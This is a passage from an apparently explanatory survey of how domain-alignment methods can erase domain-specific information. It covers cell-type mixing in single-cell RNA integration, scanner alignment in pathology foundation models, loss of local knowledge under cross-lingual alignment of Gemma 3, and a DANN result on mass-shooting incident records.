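The class proportions should be equal in both domains, so that label shift cannot explain a loss. Every method would need the same encoder, pretraining, image alterations and training time, and a control run with the matching loss weighted at zero. Researchers would choose settings without target labels and report every run. They would use the target labels only at the end, to measure accuracy, refit a classifier to the frozen features, and test whether the added feature can still be predicted from those frozen features.

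Without target labels, no method can reach the best possible accuracy on both the second and fourth versions, because their unlabelled data is identical. The benchmark should therefore also measure how many labelled target examples each method needs to distinguish them.

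## Reports from scientific and medical use

In biology and medicine, a difference between two domains may be what researchers want to study. A biologist comparing mouse and human tissue needs features that group the same kind of cell across species. The features must also show which cells exist in only one species and how diseased cells differ from healthy ones, but matching the two domains can remove this information.

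### Combining data on single cells

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies of each gene in individual cells to show which genes are active. The counts also depend on the laboratory and the sequencing method, so before comparing datasets, researchers "integrate" them by computing features that are comparable across all of them. Hrovatin, Moinfar and colleagues studied five cases where the domains differ greatly in *Integrating single-cell RNA-seq datasets with substantial batch effects* (2025).

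| Tissue | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreas | mouse, 263,140 cells | human, 192,203 cells |
| Skin | mouse, 9,816 cells | human, 24,100 cells |
| Retina | organoids, 43,505 cells | adult tissue, 54,491 cells |
| Fat | whole cells, 28,465 | cell nuclei, 57,599 |
| Retina | whole cells, 265,767 | cell nuclei, 1,775,529 |

Organoids are small tissue-like structures that laboratories grow from stem cells. The main methods use no cell-type labels in training, and the team used existing annotations only to choose settings and score the results.

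Their basic model is an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder both receive the domain, as DSAN's do. A Kullback–Leibler penalty pulls Z towards a standard bell curve. Researchers often strengthen this penalty to mix the domains better, but Hrovatin and colleagues found that doing so only shrank some features to nearly zero in every cell. When they rescaled all features to the same spread, the apparent improvement in mixing disappeared.

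They then added a discriminator to the same autoencoder and varied the adversarial loss weight, which they call Kappa. They also tested GLUE, an established adversarial method for single-cell data.

The counting argument shows that perfectly matching the features mixes a cell type with others in the domain where it is rarer. Suppose acinar cells, which make digestive enzymes, account for 10% of the mouse cells and 2% of the human cells, and have a region of feature space to themselves in the mouse data. If the features match perfectly, 10% of the human cells must also lie in that region. Since only 2% are acinar, at least four out of five human cells there belong to another type.

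In the experiments, the pancreas model increasingly mixed acinar cells with immune cells as Kappa rose, and at the highest settings it also mixed in beta cells, which make insulin. GLUE mixed acinar and immune cells with delta cells, another hormone-producing type. In the retina it mixed two kinds of support cell, astrocytes and Mueller cells, and in fat tissue it mixed fat cells with the stem and progenitor cells that produce them. The autoencoder without a discriminator easily kept these types apart.

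GLUE guards against mixing by giving less weight to cells from unbalanced populations, but it has to identify those populations in a preliminary round of integration. Errors in that round may explain why the mixing still occurred.

### Comparing a cell with its own counterpart

Hrovatin and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a cycle-consistency loss. For a mouse cell x, with encoder E and decoder G, the model computes

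z = E(x, mouse), x′ = G(z, human), z′ = E(x′, human),

and the loss is the distance between z and z′. Here x′ is the model's estimate of how the same cell would look in the human data. The loss pulls together only these two versions of one cell. If human acinar cells are rare or absent, a mouse acinar cell is still compared with an artificial human acinar cell, and nothing pushes it towards the immune cells. The loss can be zero even when the proportions of cell types differ completely.

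Earlier single-cell methods had used cycle consistency only together with a discriminator, which hid this advantage. But the cycle-consistency loss alone cannot detect when two cell types are consistently swapped, just as SPIN's round trip could not detect reversed hatch positions. Using one encoder for both species probably makes such a swap unlikely, because cells of the same type have similar gene activity in both.

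The team also replaced the single bell curve with a mixture of several, called a VampPrior. The model learns a set of artificial cells and passes them through the encoder to position the curves. Each curve tended to cover particular cell types from both domains, which improved mixing. About five curves were enough. The version with both changes is available as sysVI.

Four measures describe the results:

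- **iLISI** measures how well the domains mix among each cell's nearest neighbours. It also rises when unrelated cell types mix.
- **Normalised mutual information** compares clusters of cells with the annotated cell types.
- **The Jaccard index** does this for one type at a time. It divides the number of cells that are in both the type and its matching clusters by the number in either. If 100 acinar and 300 immune cells share one cluster, and the cluster counts as immune, the index is 0.75 for immune cells and 0 for acinar cells.
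- **Moran's I** measures whether neighbouring cells have similar activity in the same genes. The team calculated it within one sample and one cell type, and divided the value after integration by the value before.

When the team strengthened the alignment, several cell types had a lower Jaccard index with GLUE than with cycle consistency. Both methods did poorly on very similar types, such as neutrophils and monocytes. GLUE has other components that the cycle-consistency model lacks, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the adversarial loss. The test that varied Kappa in a single autoencoder is better evidence that the adversarial loss causes mixing.

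In the overall comparison, GLUE mixed the domains best and preserved the broad cell types fairly well, but its Moran's I was significantly lower than sysVI's on every dataset. scVI, a popular autoencoder without a discriminator, preserved more variation within cell types but left mouse and human beta cells separate. sysVI was between the two in both mixing domains and preserving variation within cell types.

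The Jaccard results could mean that information was either erased or misplaced. The drop in Moran's I is harder to explain by misplacement because the measure uses cells from only one domain at a time, but the drop does not prove erasure.

### When the adversarial method did better

The loss of fine detail mattered for Mueller cells. In adult tissue, some Mueller cells from the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, differ from those in the outer retina. Organoids contain cells like those in the outer retina but none like those from the fovea. GLUE merged the organoid cells with both adult groups, and scVI failed to align them with the outer retina cells. sysVI aligned the organoid and outer retina cells and kept the fovea cells separate.

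GLUE performed best on skin data, where both the mouse and human datasets contained healthy and diseased samples. It aligned diseased human cells with diseased mouse cells more strongly than any other method did. The team then removed the diseased human samples, leaving diseased mouse cells without a counterpart. GLUE no longer performed best, and its mixing of diseased mouse cells with healthy human cells increased more than sysVI's did. sysVI was also affected, partly because automatic tuning set its cycle-consistency weight to 50, compared with 2 or 5 on the other datasets.

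*UniMap* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a discriminator can also be made more selective. It uses gradient reversal with a separate discriminator for each labelled cell type, and learns lower weights for types that seem to occur in only one dataset. In a test with 35,699 immune cells of nine types, the team removed plasma cells from the labelled data and dendritic cells from the unlabelled data. UniMap kept both types in clusters of their own. Three of the other methods often classified plasma cells as B cells or T cells, and four mixed dendritic cells with other types. Several of these methods have no discriminator, so unmatched cells can be mixed even without adversarial training.

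### Matching scans of the same tissue

In medical imaging, developers can sometimes use real counterparts by scanning one tissue sample on several machines. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, scanned 323 lung-cancer specimens on six devices. Their method, ScanGen, keeps a pretrained encoder frozen and trains a small network h on its output. The loss for specimens m and n and scanners 1 and 2 is

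(1 − α) · d(h(m₁), h(m₂))² + α · max(0, r − d(h(m₁), h(n₁)))²,

where d is a distance. The first term pulls together two scans of the same specimen, and the second pushes different specimens from the same scanner apart until their distance reaches r. The network also learns to predict mutations in EGFR, a gene that affects the choice of treatment, from separate labelled slides.

The table compares five encoders on 224 test specimens. AUC is the probability that a specimen with the mutation scores higher than one without it. Scanner variation is the standard deviation of a specimen's scores across scanners, divided by the absolute value of their mean.

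| Encoder | AUC before | AUC with ScanGen | Variation before | Variation with ScanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.443 | 0.206 |
| GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.215 |

The baseline also had the network h, so the gains come from the new loss and the paired scans it used. The AUC rose for all five encoders, which shows that useful information survived. Low scanner variation alone would not show this, because a model that gave every specimen the same nonzero score would have no scanner variation.

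Pairing avoids the problem of unequal proportions because both scans show the same specimen, but it does not protect information that only one domain records. Suppose some patients had records at both hospitals in the earlier example. Only the target record would include the blood test, so an encoder would have to ignore the test to give both records the same features for every patient. The same could happen to a detail that only a newer scanner can resolve.

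In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review of 705 studies, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) warn of this kind of loss, which they call over-alignment. Scanner and hospital can be related to how visible a lesion is, how common a disease is, or how doctors label it. Reducing the overall difference between domains may therefore suppress useful variation, or align images that were acquired in similar ways but show different diseases.

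The three alignment studies that the review cites here, including ScanGen, all report gains. Vardi and colleagues reduced a form of maximum mean discrepancy between hospitals. Balanced accuracy on a lung-cancer task rose from 78.8% to 84.9% when they had unlabelled images from the target hospital, and from 81.6% to 83.8% on hospitals absent from the training data. The third study aligned CT and MRI scans but also changed the architecture and several losses, so the review could not attribute its results to alignment alone. The warning about over-alignment is plausible, but none of the three studies tested it directly.

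*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) comes closer to a test. Its method, SPECTRA, fine-tunes the encoder itself on images of the same tissue locations under different scanners and chemical stains. Given one image, the model has to pick out the same location among 900 images from another scanner or stain. The paper applied it to seven encoders and then measured a robustness index,

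R = SO / (SO + OS).

SO counts the nearest neighbours that share an image's class but come from another medical centre, and OS counts those that come from the same centre but have a different class. The index rose for every encoder, with the range across encoders moving from 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91.

This index cannot detect the main form of over-alignment because it leaves out neighbours that belong to another class and come from another centre. Class purity, the share of neighbours with the same class, includes them. After alignment, class purity fell slightly, by 0.010 to 0.030, for every encoder on images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. Classification accuracy changed little, by between −0.015 and +0.009. SPECTRA improved the average results for predicting gene activity and classifying whole slides, but calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and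 actual frequencies, became worse for several encoders.

### Losing local answers in language models

A language model should give the same answer in every language when asked how much of the human body is water, but a different answer in Greek than in Korean when asked for the emergency number. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, measured how making a model's internal features more similar across languages affects its answers to both kinds of question.

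They tested four methods, none of which is DANN. The first trains the model on instructions and answers translated into several languages. The second also pulls the features of translated sentences together in a middle layer and pushes those of unrelated sentences apart. The third trains the model to prefer answers in the language of the question. The fourth adds a vector that shifts the model's internal activity towards English, without changing its weights.

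The team applied them to a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They tested general knowledge with Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and local knowledge with BLEND, a set of questions about everyday life in different countries. The team removed the country's name from each BLEND question, so the language was the only clue to the right answer.

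All four methods raised average accuracy on general questions and lowered it on local ones. Matching translated sentences gained 2.3 percentage points on general questions and lost 2.7 on local ones. Training on preferences gained 1.9 points and lost 3.4. During training, the models also became more likely to choose answers associated with the United States or Britain.

A question about emergency numbers keeps nearly the same meaning when translated, but its correct answer changes. In this situation, by Stojanov and colleagues' second proposition, one classifier cannot be right in both domains if the features no longer reveal the domain.

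To restore local answers, Han and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on the same questions with and without the country's name. They added the average difference at layer 28 of 48 and the vector that points towards English at layer 20. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in the deeper layers, so a change there interfered less with general knowledge. The table gives average accuracy in percent before and after this steering.

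| Model | General, before | General, after | Local, before | Local, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not aligned | 58.9 | 59.4 | 47.6 | 55.4 |
| Trained on translations | 59.7 | 60.1 | 46.9 | 54.4 |
| Trained on preferences | 60.8 | 61.0 | 44.3 | 50.9 |

The steered models gave more local answers than the original model had, so alignment had left much of this knowledge intact. But steering helped the unaligned model most. The gap between it and the model trained on preferences grew from 3.4 points to 4.5, so steering improved access to local knowledge in general without undoing the effect of alignment. The added vector may work partly by signaling that a local answer is wanted.

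Han and colleagues conclude that alignment permanently removed some of the knowledge. The remaining gap does not prove this, because another intervention might recover more. Asking the aligned models the original questions, with the country named, would test this more directly.

### Incident records with missing fields

Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *MASH-Bench*, report a case that seems to favour DANN. They combined 6,968 records of mass shootings from four American databases and trained models to use other details in the records to identify the incidents with the most victims. The hardest target was the Gun Violence Archive, where only 2 or 11 of the 6,162 records belonged to the most severe class, depending on the definition.

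DANN was the only adaptation method tested that flagged any severe incidents. Its recall, the share of severe incidents it flagged, averaged 0.28 and reached 0.47 in the best configuration. Recall was zero for the unadapted baseline, for CORAL, which matches the correlations between features, and for a method that reweights source records to resemble the target. Correcting the predictions with the true class proportions did not help either.

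However, DANN's precision, the share of flagged incidents that were severe, averaged only 0.0019. Flagging every record would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.0003 or 0.0018, depending on the definition. Sharma and Sharma acknowledge that DANN achieved high recall by flagging most of the archive.

The problem is also the reverse of the blood test, because the target lacks information that the source has. Five fields, including the type of location and the person's age, are "Unknown" throughout the Gun Violence Archive. The only usable input fields left are whether the location was open or closed and whether there was more than one shooter, so a model can only flag whole groups of records with the same values. DANN can gain by learning to ignore the five fields, and it has no target-specific information to discard.

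A control experiment suggests that this may explain most of the result. Sharma and Sharma removed the five fields from all the databases and trained a model without adaptation. On the archive, its recall was 0.745 and its precision was 0.002. They call this result degenerate because the model flagged almost everything, but DANN's result looks much the same. On the other three databases, where recall had been between 0.54 and 0.80, removing the fields reduced it to zero, so those fields had carried nearly all the useful information.

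DANN also used a small neural network, while the other methods used decision trees. Training the same network without the discriminator would show how much of the gain came from matching.

### Limits of these reports

Researchers chose most of these cases because they expected a problem or wanted to test a solution. Hrovatin and colleagues selected datasets that are hard to integrate, and Han and colleagues questions whose answers depend on the country, so neither study can show how often alignment causes such losses in ordinary use. Hrovatin and colleagues also ran each setting only three times, and chose settings using a score that gave 60% of the weight to preserving biology and 40% to mixing. A user who wanted to transfer labels between species might reasonably prefer stronger mixing.

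The correct answers used for scoring are uncertain too. Two cell types can have the same name in organoids and adult tissue but differ biologically, so a measure that rewards merging them may reward an error. No method could consistently separate diabetic from healthy beta cells across species, but the two do not form separate groups even in the human data alone. In the language study, only the answer for Spain counts as correct for a Spanish question, and only the answer for Algeria for an Arabic one, so a model that answered for Mexico or Egypt would be marked wrong.

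Many studies also change several components at once. Phuntsho and colleagues found that 473 of their 705 studies included a controlled comparison from the same pretrained model. Only 173 had a confirmed test on independent external data, and 10 reported on calibration or uncertainty, even though SPECTRA made calibration worse for some encoders.
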